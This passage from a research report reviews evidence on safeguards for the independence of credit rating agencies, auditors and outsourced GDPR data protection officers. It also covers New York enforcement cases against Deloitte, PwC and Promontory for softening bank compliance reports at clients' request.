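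Investors might have reacted less to downgrades because they trusted rating agencies less after the crisis. A later study by deHaan, *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2017), found that corporate ratings became better at predicting default after the crisis even as investors relied on them less. If that is right, weaker price reactions are poor evidence that the ratings had become less informative. There is stronger evidence that agencies became more cautious.

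Caution hurt borrowers either way. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the law, compared with similar unrated companies. Another downgrade would have been very expensive for these low-rated companies.

Neither study covers structured debt, where the agencies had done the most damage. The agencies eventually paid for that damage under other laws. S&P settled with the US Justice Department and a group of states for about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's did so for about $860 million in 2017. These large settlements came about a decade after the ratings, by which time many of the people who had assigned them would have left or retired.

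### Rotation of raters and auditors

In 2011 the European Commission proposed requiring issuers to change their rating agency regularly, in most cases after three years. The final 2013 regulation kept rotation only for re-securitisations, which are securities built from pieces of earlier structured deals. An agency may rate new re-securitisations backed by one originator's assets for at most four years, and must then take a break of up to four years. Small agencies are exempt.

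Hardly anybody was selling re-securitisations by then, because the crisis had destroyed demand for them. Since 2019 the EU has banned most of them. The rule therefore applies to almost nothing, and we can't learn from it whether rotation improves ratings.

Company audits offer far more evidence. Italy has required listed companies to change their audit firm every nine years since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that a new audit firm charged about 16% less than normal in its first year and more than normal later. This is the low-balling that DeAngelo described. Audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later, presumably because the new auditor was still learning how the company worked.

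A second Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), found that auditors became more conservative in their last three years with a client, when they had less future income from it to protect. Together, the two studies suggest that rotation makes auditors less competent at the beginning of their time with a client and more independent towards the end.

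South Korea required companies to rotate audit firms from 2006 to 2010. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found no significant change in audit quality, but audit fees rose. The US audit regulator considered the same requirement in 2011 but dropped the idea after strong opposition from companies and Congress. The EU adopted mandatory rotation in 2014, with a basic limit of ten years that member states can extend to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender.

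Rotating only the lead partner costs less, because the firm keeps its files and most of its staff. The best evidence in its favour comes from China, where auditors must report to the government the corrections they make to clients' draft accounts. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used these confidential records in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* and found that auditors made more corrections in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year. In theory, rotation should help most in those two years.

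The American results are weaker. Sarbanes-Oxley cut the time a lead partner may audit the same company from seven years to five. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found that companies discovered more past errors after a new partner arrived, but did not make fewer new ones. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used the regulator's data on partners and found little sign that audit quality declined over a partner's five years or improved under a new one. The regulator also inspects American partners' audits, which may already catch some of the problems a new partner would find.

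### Public inspection of auditors

Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced these reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its staff review the files of selected audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They inspect the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years.

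Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but for years China and several European countries refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) used this refusal to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls and allowed less manipulation of earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

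Governments decided which auditors the inspectors could examine, so clients' choices can't easily explain the result. But auditors could also have issued more warnings to protect themselves, as the rating agencies may have done after Dodd-Frank.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examines auditors' opinions on internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. Auditors of larger American companies must give these opinions. When PCAOB inspectors found more faults in an audit firm's work on controls, the firm afterwards issued more adverse opinions. It issued more of them to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so the extra criticism was deserved. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the firms were doing more work.

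Auditors whom inspectors couldn't check seem to have had much to improve. When the PCAOB gained access to China and Hong Kong in 2022, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed. In 2024, they found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they examined worldwide, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these figures don't describe the average audit.

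An auditor can cheat if it knows which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections with the help of people who worked at the PCAOB or had recently left it for KPMG. The KPMG staff then reworked some of the files due for inspection. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams.

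### What examiners find at rating agencies

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the SEC to examine every registered rating agency each year. Examiners check whether an agency follows securities law and its own procedures, but they may not judge its ratings or methods, so their task is narrower than that of the PCAOB's inspectors. The annual staff report from the SEC (2025) covers ten agencies and describes apparent violations at eight of them.

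An analyst at one of the three largest agencies voted on an issuer's rating while owning its securities. The agency reported this itself and dismissed the analyst. A senior employee involved in sales at a small agency told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and the agency then hurriedly called a meeting to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings, but accepted that it could look like one. Examiners had previously criticised a small agency for measuring analysts' performance in a way that rewarded speed and served its sales targets. That agency dropped the system, but SEC staff still saw weaknesses that could affect its ratings.

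Two agencies had no record of why they gave part of an asset-backed deal a rating materially different from the one their model implied. Griffin and Tang found that unexplained departures of this kind had enlarged the AAA portions of CDOs before the crisis. Another agency failed to apply all the relevant parts of its own method to one borrower for about five years.

Some of these failures are minor, and in several cases the agency found the problem before the examiners did. An examiner can establish that an agency broke a rule about share ownership, but investors must judge for themselves whether the ratings are any good. No study comparable to those of Lamoreaux or DeFond and Lennox shows that these examinations make ratings more accurate.

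The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the EU, is similarly barred from interfering with the content of ratings, but it can fine agencies for conflicts of interest. It fined Fitch about €5.1 million in 2019, Moody's about €3.7 million in 2021 and the German agency Scope about €2.2 million in 2024. The Fitch case concerned ratings of companies that had a large Fitch shareholder on their boards.

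Private ratings, which agencies do not publish, now worry supervisors in both the US and Europe. SEC staff think agencies face more pressure to please clients when they issue these ratings, because few outsiders can check them. A study covered in The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) concluded that private ratings systematically understate risk. Scope Ratings' *ESMA Call for Evidence* (2026), its response to ESMA's call in May 2026, attached newspaper reports of rating agencies arguing in public over private credit.

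### Bans on side services

Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Sarbanes-Oxley then barred auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations and internal audit. Tax advice stayed legal if the client's audit committee approved it in advance. The EU has its own list of banned services and caps the fees for permitted ones at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

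The evidence for the ban was weaker than the Enron story suggests. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditor manipulated their earnings more, but Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) showed that this result depended on the measures of manipulation and fees.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, used a better measure of accuracy: whether a company later had to correct its accounts. They obtained fee data for years before companies had to disclose it. Companies that bought computer system design or internal audit from their auditor were not significantly more likely to correct their accounts. Those that bought tax services made corrections less often, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful from the tax work. Companies that bought some other, unspecified services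 made corrections more often.

These studies cover what a client had already bought, but an auditor may be more influenced by what it hopes to sell. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, found that before Sarbanes-Oxley, audits were weaker where the client went on to buy much more consulting. They found no such pattern afterwards. This is probably the best evidence that the reform helped, although inspections began at about the same time and could have had the same effect.

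The Indian study of rating agencies found a clearer link between side services and generous assessments than most audit studies do. One reason may be that auditors have more to fear from lawsuits and inspectors than rating agencies do. Leniency is also harder to measure in an audit than in a rating half a notch too high, because nearly all audits end in a clean opinion.

### Limits on income from one client

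The international ethics code for accountants requires an outside accountant to review an audit before the audit firm signs its opinion if the listed client has provided more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years running. After five years above 15%, the firm must normally resign. EU law uses the same threshold, but after three years above it, the client's audit committee must decide whether the auditor may stay, for at most two more years.

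The limit still leaves room for an auditor to gain by lying. Suppose an auditor earns 15% of its profit from one client and would lose all its clients if it were exposed. Under the deterrence condition, it gains by lying whenever the chance of exposure is below 15%. The chance could easily be lower than that if the problem is well hidden.

The limit also doesn't constrain the largest firms. The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who served Enron depended on it far more. To restrain those partners, a limit would have to apply to the income of an office or a partner.

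Studies of large clients give mixed results. Reynolds and Francis (2001), in *Does Size Matter?*, found that offices of the biggest American audit firms treated their largest clients more strictly, as one would expect if scandals at large clients do the most harm. In China, Chen, Sun and Wu (2010) found that individual auditors were easier on their most important clients until 2000. This pattern disappeared once the authorities began to punish auditors more often and investors could sue. Fee dependence therefore seems to do most harm where exposure is unlikely or brings only light penalties. Neither study tests the 15% limit.

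The rule for American rating agencies is stricter on paper. An agency may not rate an issuer at the issuer's request if that issuer supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous year. But the SEC can grant exemptions, and gave Kroll Bond Rating Agency a temporary one. A small agency can easily pass 10% by winning one large client, so a strict limit meant to protect investors from bias also protects large agencies from competition.

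The SEC enforced the rule in 2022, when it fined Egan-Jones $1.7 million in a case that included ratings for a client above the limit and the chief executive's involvement in both sales and ratings. *SEC Casts Doubt On Egan-Jones' Reentry Into Bond Ratings* (Corso, 2026) reports that Egan-Jones has since asked to return to rating government bonds, 13 years after it lost permission, but that the SEC has expressed concern that the firm is not ready.

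### The reforms compared

The table grades the evidence on whether each safeguard made assessments more accurate. A low grade can mean that nobody has tested the safeguard properly, so it doesn't prove that the safeguard failed.

| Safeguard | Setting | Design | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside appointment | US structured debt | A board would have assigned the first rater | The SEC never adopted it | None |
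| Sales staff may not choose the assessor | US home appraisals, from 2009 | Ding and Nakamura studied approved and rejected loan applications | Fewer inflated valuations and more low ones; still inflated on average | Moderate |
| Deal data for agencies not hired | US structured debt, from 2010 | Rule 17g-5; no controlled study | Hardly any unsolicited ratings | Weak |
| Liability | US corporate bonds, from 2010 | Dimitrov and colleagues compared ratings before and after Dodd-Frank | Lower ratings; smaller price reactions to downgrades | Moderate for caution, weak for lost information |
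| Rotation of rating agencies | EU re-securitisations, from 2013 | No study | Almost no deals to which the rule applies | None |
| Rotation of audit firms | Italy, South Korea | Comparisons by length of service and before and after the rule | Higher costs; stricter late in a term in Italy, weaker just after a change | Moderate, mixed |
| Rotation of audit partners | China, United States | Records of corrections in China; errors and regulator's data in the US | More corrections around a change in China; little gain in the US | Moderate, mixed |
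| Public inspection | Auditors of US-listed companies | Lamoreaux compared auditors within and beyond inspectors' reach; DeFond and Lennox tracked firms' responses to criticism | More warnings, including to clients with real misstatements | Fairly strong |
| Public examination without power to judge ratings | US rating agencies | Annual SEC examinations | Examiners find breaches of conflict rules; effect on accuracy unknown | Weak |
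| Bans on side services | US company audits, from 2003 | Links between fees and later corrections; comparison before and after the ban | Little sign of harm from the banned services; some sign that hopes of future sales had weakened audits | Weak to moderate |
| Limits on income from one client | Company audits (15%), US rating agencies (10%) | Studies of large clients, none of the limits themselves | Depends on how likely and costly exposure is | Weak |

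## Surveys and rulings on outsourced data protection officers

Many reforms of rating agencies and company auditors tried to change what an assessor could gain by pleasing a client. The GDPR mostly leaves those incentives unchanged. An organisation chooses and pays its data protection officer (DPO), and no second party routinely repeats the DPO's checks. Articles 37 to 39 instead restrict how the organisation may treat the DPO after the appointment. The restrictions cover contractors as well as employees, but a service contract can weaken every one of them.

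| Safeguard | What the GDPR requires | How a service contract can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | The organisation may not tell the DPO how to do the job | The contract defines the service so narrowly that extra checks cost extra |
| No dismissal or penalty for doing the job | The organisation may not punish a DPO for unwelcome advice | The client lets the contract expire |
| Access to the top | The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management | The DPO deals with whichever manager handles the contract |
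| Adequate resources | The organisation provides the time, money and access that the DPO needs | The client buys a fixed number of hours from the cheapest bidder |
| No conflicting tasks | Other work must not create a conflict of interests | The client buys compliance work from the firm that will monitor it |

Some of these practices are illegal, though they may go unnoticed. Letting a DPO's contract expire is usually legal, and the client doesn't have to explain why. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a client may not unfairly end a service contract because of the DPO's work. The guidelines also encourage stable contracts, but the GDPR sets no minimum term. The European Commission's first draft, in 2012, would have required a term of at least two years for every DPO, and the European Parliament wanted four years for employees and two for contractors. The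 final text included neither requirement.

The EU sets stricter rules for its own institutions in a separate regulation. Their DPO must normally be a member of staff. An institution may hire a contractor only if its size justifies this and it doesn't share a DPO with another institution, according to *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board, through which national authorities coordinate their work. The DPO serves a term of three to five years, and the institution can't end it early without the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions. The GDPR doesn't require a company to get anyone's consent to dismiss its DPO.

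### What organisations said about their DPOs

In 2023, 25 authorities examined the position of data protection officers (DPOs), most of them with a shared questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organisations (a response rate of about 35%) and 2,382 from DPOs (12%).

The EDPB called the results "encouraging" in its press release on the exercise, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most DPOs said they had the skills and means to do the job and received no instructions on how to do it. But in the median country, 14% of respondents said the DPO received such instructions. The figure was above 20% in eight countries and reached 35% in Croatia.

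Conflicting roles were more common. Averaged across countries, 21% of respondents said that the DPO helped decide how to process personal data, 20% that the DPO was responsible for making sure the processing was lawful, and 36% that the DPO drafted or carried out the assessments that the law requires before risky new projects. The organisation is supposed to do these assessments itself, with the DPO's advice. A DPO who does any of this work may later have to judge it. Ireland's authority found DPOs who were also their organisation's chief executive or chief financial officer.

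An average of 91% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient where authorities questioned only private organisations, compared with 66% where they questioned only public bodies. Fewer than half of the DPOs who had a budget controlled it themselves, and one authority warned that a DPO without this control might hold back criticism for fear of a budget cut.

Very few respondents reported that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. The share ranged from zero to 4.35%, and the top figure matches the result for the EU institutions, where three of 69 respondents reported it. DPOs there have the strongest legal protection of any in the survey. Three people are too few to show that the protection fails, but they were reporting their own experience, whereas an organisation that had punished its DPO would have little reason to tell a regulator.

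This problem affects most of the survey. Organisations consistently gave a rosier account than DPOs did.

| Average share of respondents who said that | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation had clearly defined the DPO's tasks in writing | 86% | 71% |
| The DPO always had enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation followed the DPO's opinions very well | 61% | 47% |
| The organisation involved the DPO in data protection issues all the time | 28% | 21% |

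Most authorities questioned either organisations or DPOs, so the two columns largely describe different countries, and some of the gap may reflect real differences between those countries. But answers also varied with how the authority asked. Organisations under formal investigation reported better compliance than respondents to large anonymous surveys. Phil Lee, a privacy consultant, told the IAPP that organisations had an obvious incentive to look good because authorities could open investigations based on their answers.

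The averages also weight every authority equally, although one processed ten answers and another 10,257, more than half the total. Austria's authority examined 11 banks and found no significant problems. Its result counts as much as Croatia's, which is based on about 3,000 replies.

The survey is particularly weak on outsourced DPOs. The EDPB acknowledges that a DPO with 50 clients may have filled in the questionnaire only once. When asked about the length of their appointment, some respondents gave the term of the contract and others the time already served, so the answers don't show how long an outside DPO can expect to keep a client. The EDPB also did not compare outside DPOs with DPOs who are employees on instructions, resources or anything else that bears on independence.

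### What national authorities found

The authorities' own reports, collected in the EDPB's *Appendix 1.2* (2024), give more detail on outsourcing. On average, 70% of the DPOs surveyed were employees of their organisation, but in Spain 86% of respondents were not. Only 58% of the Spanish respondents had a permanent relationship with the organisation. The Spanish authority worries that many organisations appoint an outside DPO as a formality, though it viewed the overall survey results very positively.

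The Dutch authority saw the clearest examples of pressure through the contract. One organisation ended a DPO's service agreement early, and another chose not to renew one. Both DPOs told the authority they felt their clients had punished them for doing their job. The authority met the first organisation's management and sent written questions to the second. The DPOs' accounts don't prove the clients' motives, and a client can easily give another reason, such as price.

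The terms of some contracts conflict with the DPO's independence. Poland's authority found organisations that had signed a data processing agreement with their outside DPO. Companies normally sign these agreements with suppliers that handle data on their behalf, such as payroll firms, and the law requires those suppliers to follow the client's instructions. A DPO who signs one is therefore bound to follow instructions on personal data that a DPO must be free from.

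Many outside DPOs are short of time. Hungary's authority knew of DPOs whom more than 100 organisations had appointed, and doubted that they could do the work properly. In August 2023 the Belgian authority found that a municipality had broken the GDPR, partly because it gave its outside DPO only 120 hours a year and little or no direct contact with top management. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year could give 120 hours to each of 15 clients, but only 18 hours to each of 100. A firm can share the work among its staff, and a small shop needs less than a municipality, but some of these clients can't be getting much for their money. French investigators likewise found that DPOs were more often short of time when several organisations shared them.

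Outside DPOs also had conflicts of interest. In Poland, some firms set up a client's data protection programme and then assessed it as the client's DPO. Danish law firms served as DPO for several municipalities, and some also advised those municipalities and handled their legal cases. A lawyer defending a municipality has to take its side, which its DPO can't do. Denmark's data protection authority opened an investigation into municipalities' use of outside DPOs. Another authority found the same outside DPO serving both a company and a supplier that processed data for it, although the company was supposed to check the supplier's work.

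These reports show that the problems exist but not how common they are, because authorities tend to hear about the arrangements that go wrong. Several authorities also found just as much to criticise in DPOs who were employees.

### Two dismissals before the EU's highest court

In two German cases, both about DPOs who were employees, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on how far the law protects a DPO's job. The engineering company Leistritz dismissed the head of its legal team in 2018, less than six months after making her its DPO. It was reorganising and planned to outsource both its legal advice and the DPO's work. German law allows an employer to dismiss such a DPO only for a very serious reason, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection, and Leistritz's reorganisation did not meet that standard.

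In June 2022 the court held that a country may protect its DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as this doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims. For example, a national law may not prevent the dismissal of a DPO who lacks the necessary skills or can't act independently. The German courts then treated the dismissal as invalid.

The court also said that the GDPR's own ban on dismissal covers both employees and contractors, but it applies only when the organisation dismisses the DPO for doing the job. The German rule in the Leistritz case protects an employment contract, which an outside DPO doesn't have. Strong protection for employees may therefore encourage companies that want an easily replaceable DPO to hire a contractor.

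The second case involved X-FAB Dresden, part of a chipmaking group. Its DPO also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The company removed him as DPO in 2017 after a state data protection authority objected to him holding both roles. In February 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a DPO may have other duties, but not ones that involve deciding why and how personal data is processed. National courts must apply this test case by case. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided that the chair of a works council could not also be DPO, since the council decides what personal data to request from the employer and how to use it.

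The X-FAB test should identify a conflict of interest when an outsourcing firm designs a client's data processing and then monitors it. The test seems unlikely to cover financial dependence. A DPO who earns nearly all their income from one client may have no conflicting tasks, and the GDPR has no limit on income from one client like those that apply to auditors and American rating agencies.

### Fines and proposed changes

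The best-known fines also mostly concern people inside the organisation. In April 2020 Belgium's authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its DPO also headed its audit, risk and compliance departments. In 2022 the Berlin authority fined a company in an e-commerce group €525,000 because its DPO was supposed to monitor two other companies in the group that processed data for it, and he was managing director of both. The authority had warned the company a year earlier, but it had not resolved the conflict.

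Norway's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Telenor 4 million kroner in 2025 over its internal controls and the position of its DPO, including the DPO's access to top management. Austria's authority fined a medical company in 2019 for failings that included not appointing a DPO.

None of these four cases involved a firm that sells DPO services to unrelated clients. The Berlin case comes closest because the DPO ran separate companies, though they belonged to the same group. Four well-known cases are too few to estimate what share of all enforcement involves outside DPOs. The Belgian decision on the municipality shows that authorities sometimes act on outsourcing.

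Even a complete count could mislead, because some violations are easier to prove than others. An authority can see from an organisation chart that the DPO also runs the audit department. But it would need evidence of a client's reasons to show that the client dropped an outside DPO for giving unwelcome advice. France's authority says it is hard to know which organisations to investigate unless a current or former DPO complains. An outside DPO who complains about one client may also worry about what other clients will think.

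In some countries, data protection authorities can't fine public bodies. The Czech and Croatian authorities both think this exemption has weakened compliance. The Dutch authority had imposed several fines that involved the DPO's position, but mostly as an aggravating factor or a side finding.

The EDPB recommends that organisations set out the DPO's duties and working conditions in an engagement letter, and that DPOs be able to collect evidence of interference. Such evidence could help a DPO prove why a contract ended, but a client could still let the contract lapse. The EDPB also wants to expand the 2017 guidelines. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would make extensive changes to the GDPR but would not change the rules on DPO independence.

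Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, but a government bill would have replaced the DPO with a "senior responsible individual" from the organisation's senior management. This would have ended the outsourced DPO as a legal post. The bill lapsed before the 2024 election, and the data law that Parliament passed in 2025 kept DPOs.

### Whether outsourcing makes a DPO independent

Firms that sell DPO services often advertise independence as a benefit, and some say that outsourcing guarantees it. Outsourcing does make one kind of conflict, the kind found at Proximus, less likely, because an outsider doesn't usually run the client's audit department or sit on its board. An outside DPO also isn't hoping for a promotion from the client, and one with many clients can afford to lose one.

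Having many clients helps an outside data protection officer (DPO) report problems, but not find them. Suppose an employed DPO finds 80% of serious problems and reports half of those to top management, while an outside DPO with less time finds 40% and reports 90% of those. Management would then hear about 40% of the serious problems from the employee and 36% from the outsider, even though the outsider is more independent. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result.

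The deterrence condition also looks weak. A DPO publishes no findings, so outsiders will rarely learn that one ignored a problem. If they do, the penalty falls on the organisation. Liechtenstein's authority points out that a DPO who has carried out the legal tasks is never liable for the organisation's violations. A careless outside DPO might lose clients or face a claim under the contract if the carelessness is discovered, but often it won't be.

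Some German providers list easier termination among the advantages of hiring an outside DPO, but being easier to terminate also makes the DPO's independence doubtful.

French research describes the profession but doesn't settle the question. A 2021 survey of 1,811 DPOs, backed by the labour ministry, found that 47% came from fields other than law and IT, and that a third had received no GDPR training since 2016. Bruno Rasle, a former DPO, interviewed 26 DPOs in serious difficulty, some of them isolated or dismissed, for a 2023 study of how such situations arise and how to prevent them. Because he chose people already in difficulty, his study can't show how common such situations are.

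Neither these studies nor the EDPB's exercise measures whether outsourced DPOs do better or worse than employees. The contracts in the Netherlands and Poland show that outsourcing does not guarantee independence, though outsourced DPOs could still be more independent on average.

Authorities could find out more using records they already partly hold. Organisations must tell them who their DPO is, and more than 700,000 in the European Economic Area had registered one by 2023, according to IAPP research cited by the EDPB. An authority could inspect a random sample of organisations of similar size in the same industry, some with outside DPOs and some with in-house ones, and compare its findings with what each DPO had told management. It could also check whether clients replaced their outside DPO more often after a critical report. Complaints and reported data breaches would be a poor substitute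 for inspections, because a good DPO may persuade an organisation to report breaches that others hide.

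## Enforcement cases against compliance consultants

A data protection officer's advice usually stays inside the organisation, so outsiders can seldom tell whether the officer toned it down. Compliance consultants sometimes write reports that a regulator will read, and investigators can later compare the final text with drafts and emails. New York State's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks licensed in the state, did this in three cases it settled between 2013 and 2015. In each case, a consultant hired by a bank or its lawyers changed its report in the bank's favour before regulators saw it.

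All three cases concerned payments in US dollars, most of which pass through New York. Banks there must block payments that break American sanctions on countries such as Iran and Sudan, and they use software to search payment messages for suspicious names. A foreign bank could evade the software by deleting the names, a practice investigators call wire stripping. It could also use a "cover payment", in which a separate message moved the money without identifying the customers.

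### Deloitte and the missing recommendation

In 2004, New York's banking department and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found weaknesses in the anti-money-laundering controls of Standard Chartered, a British bank. They made the bank agree to hire a qualified independent consultant, and the bank chose Deloitte's financial advisory unit.

A recommendation in Deloitte's draft report discussed how banks could manipulate cover payments to evade controls. Deloitte removed it mainly because Standard Chartered objected, according to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*. In an email quoted in Fox Business' *Deloitte to pay $10 million to settle misconduct accusations*, a Deloitte partner wrote that the passage was "too politically sensitive" for both the bank and Deloitte, so the partner had drafted "the watered-down version".

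In 2012 the bank paid New York $340 million to settle charges that it had hidden about 59,000 payments for Iranian customers between 2001 and 2007, partly by using cover payments. If the charges were right, the passage Deloitte deleted described something the bank was doing at the time, so the bank had good reason to dislike it.

A senior Deloitte employee had also illegally sent the bank two confidential reports about other clients' controls. In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to take no consulting work for a year at institutions the department regulates. Deloitte said investigators had found no evidence that it knew of the bank's alleged violations or helped to conceal them. That may well be true, but a consultant can delete a passage to please a client without knowing why the client wants it removed.

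### PwC and the reversed warning

In 2007, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ (BTMU) hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to review its past dollar payments for dealings with sanctioned countries, as part of a voluntary investigation by the bank. In May 2008, with a month of the job left, PwC discovered that the bank had told its staff to strip payment messages. The bank had denied having such a policy to regulators weeks earlier.

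The discovery cast doubt on the whole review, because PwC had been searching data that the bank supplied. PwC therefore warned in its draft that it would have used a different approach if it had known about the instructions from the start. At the bank's request, it then removed the warning and wrote that the instructions "would not have impacted the completeness of the data".

Corporate Crime Reporter's *PriceWaterhouseCoopers Unit Fined for Improperly Altering a Report* lists other changes the bank requested. PwC deleted an English translation of the instructions, which referred to "enemy countries" of the United States, and most of its discussion of wire stripping. It replaced the term "Special Instruction", which would have alerted regulators, with "Written Instruction". It also deleted a section on payments that its own search had missed because of stray characters, as in "SUD#AN". That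 last deletion helped PwC as well as the bank, because the section revealed a fault in PwC's work.

In August 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million, and its regulatory advisory unit accepted a two-year ban on new consulting work at institutions the department regulates. The payment roughly equalled PwC's fees and expenses for the job plus the cost of the investigation (Taipei Times, 2014). PwC replied that the case concerned a single engagement it had completed more than six years earlier (Accounting Today, *PwC Fined $25 Million for Altering Bank Money Laundering Report*).

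BTMU paid far more than PwC. It settled with the department for $250 million in 2013 over the payments themselves, and later announced that it would pay another $315 million over its instructions to PwC and its disclosures to the department. Most of the safeguards discussed so far are meant to make an assessor refuse such requests, but a penalty of this size also gives the auditee a reason not to make them.

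### Promontory and the softened wording

Standard Chartered's lawyers hired Promontory, a Washington consulting firm, in April 2010 to identify past payments that might have broken sanctions. Promontory had already been advising the bank on sanctions compliance for a year. It earned $54.5 million from the review and $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014. New York's regulators relied partly on Promontory's findings when they negotiated the bank's 2012 settlement.

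The department concluded in August 2015 that Promontory had shown a lack of independent judgement. Some of the changes came from the bank's lawyers and others from Promontory. The examples below come from Courthouse News' *NY Slams Consultant Over Chartered Scandal* and from the lawyer Zagaris (2016), who reviewed all three New York cases.

| Wording in the draft | Requested replacement | Who asked for it |
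|---|---|---|
| Transactions that "should be called to the attention of the authorities" | Transactions that might interest the authorities | A lawyer for the bank |
| "Potential violations" | "Payments with a US nexus", followed by a long qualification | A lawyer for the bank |
| "New Potential Violations" (a heading) | "Highlights of Changes" | A Promontory managing director |
| "Missed terms" (the title of a table) | "Transactions containing geographic references", or something equally "sterile" | A Promontory senior analyst |

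Promontory said the department had taken a handful of emails out of context. The firm had reviewed about 131,000 transactions worth more than $590 billion, and it said a two-year investigation had found "no substantive errors". The firm had a point about some of the wording. A lawyer can reasonably object when a consultant calls a payment a potential violation before the legal question is settled, and an analyst told investigators that by "sterile" he meant more factually accurate.

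The department also found that Promontory had left out timelines that would have shown violations increasing. Such an omission can make a report misleading even if it counts every transaction correctly, and a dispute about legal terms doesn't explain it. One of Promontory's senior analysts had written that the most important thing was to finish the project "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank.

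Promontory promised to fight the department in court, then settled within about two weeks. It paid $15 million and agreed that for six months it would take no new work requiring access to confidential supervisory information, though it could continue its existing work. The department's settlement agreement, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015), states that in certain instances the firm's actions did not meet the department's current requirements. Promontory did not admit that it lacked independence, and its lawyer said the firm would not have settled if that admission had been required.

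The department had reasons to settle as well. It does not regulate consultants, and Zagaris notes that settling avoided a possible court challenge to its authority to issue findings against one. Promontory's lawyer had also accused the department of a conflict of interest. Benjamin Lawsky, who had led the department during most of the investigation, had just left to start a consulting firm, which might gain from Promontory's suspension.

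### How far three cases can take us

These cases show how the fear of losing a client affects reports more directly than any of the statistical studies can. We know what the consultant first wrote, who objected and what replaced it, and some of the people involved wrote down their reasons. The cases also show that a report can be softened one phrase at a time, without anyone deciding to write a false one. An AI developer that comments on an evaluator's draft has the same opportunity to soften it.

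The penalties look small compared with the value of the clients. Suppose Promontory made a 20% profit on its $66.9 million from Standard Chartered, or about $13.4 million, and would have lost all of that profit by refusing the changes. A $15 million penalty would then deter it only if the chance of exposure were above 89%. The temporary ban and the damage to its reputation also hurt Promontory, but nobody has published an estimate of either. The department took about four years or more to act after each report.

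These cases can't show how often consultants soften their reports. The department found the three while pursuing the banks for something else, and nobody has published the drafts of a random sample of consultants' reports. Three bad reports would suggest a corrupt industry if they came from a total of ten, but not from a total of a thousand. The well-known DPO fines have the same limitation. The facts are also partly untested, because the cases settled and no court heard the consultants' side.

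A consultant who knows what a client will object to can leave it out of the first draft, and an investigator who compares drafts will then find no sign that the consultant softened the report. The worst consultants could therefore have the files with the least evidence of softening.

### The code of conduct that followed

Deloitte's 2013 settlement included a code of conduct that the department planned to apply to every independent consultant that a bank hires under one of its agreements or orders. Accounting Today sets out the terms:

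- The bank and the consultant disclose all the consultant's work for the bank in the previous three years.
- Their contract says that the consultant's conclusions must rest on its own judgement.
- The final report lists everyone at the bank who commented on the substance of the drafts.
- The consultant tells the department about any disagreement with the bank over an important matter.
- The bank and the consultant keep records of recommendations that the bank rejected, and give them to the department.
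- The department meets the consultant at least once a month, and may do so without the bank present.
- The consultant has procedures to keep supervisory information confidential.

The department can enforce the code because state law lets it cut off consultants' access to confidential supervisory information, and consultants can do hardly any work at a regulated bank without that information.

Under the code, the bank still chooses and pays the consultant, and no rule limits the consultant's future work for the bank. In the deterrence condition, the code raises the chance of exposure but doesn't change the bank's value to the consultant as a client. The duty to report disagreements may also help a consultant resist pressure from the bank, because the consultant can say it would have to report a deletion to the regulator.

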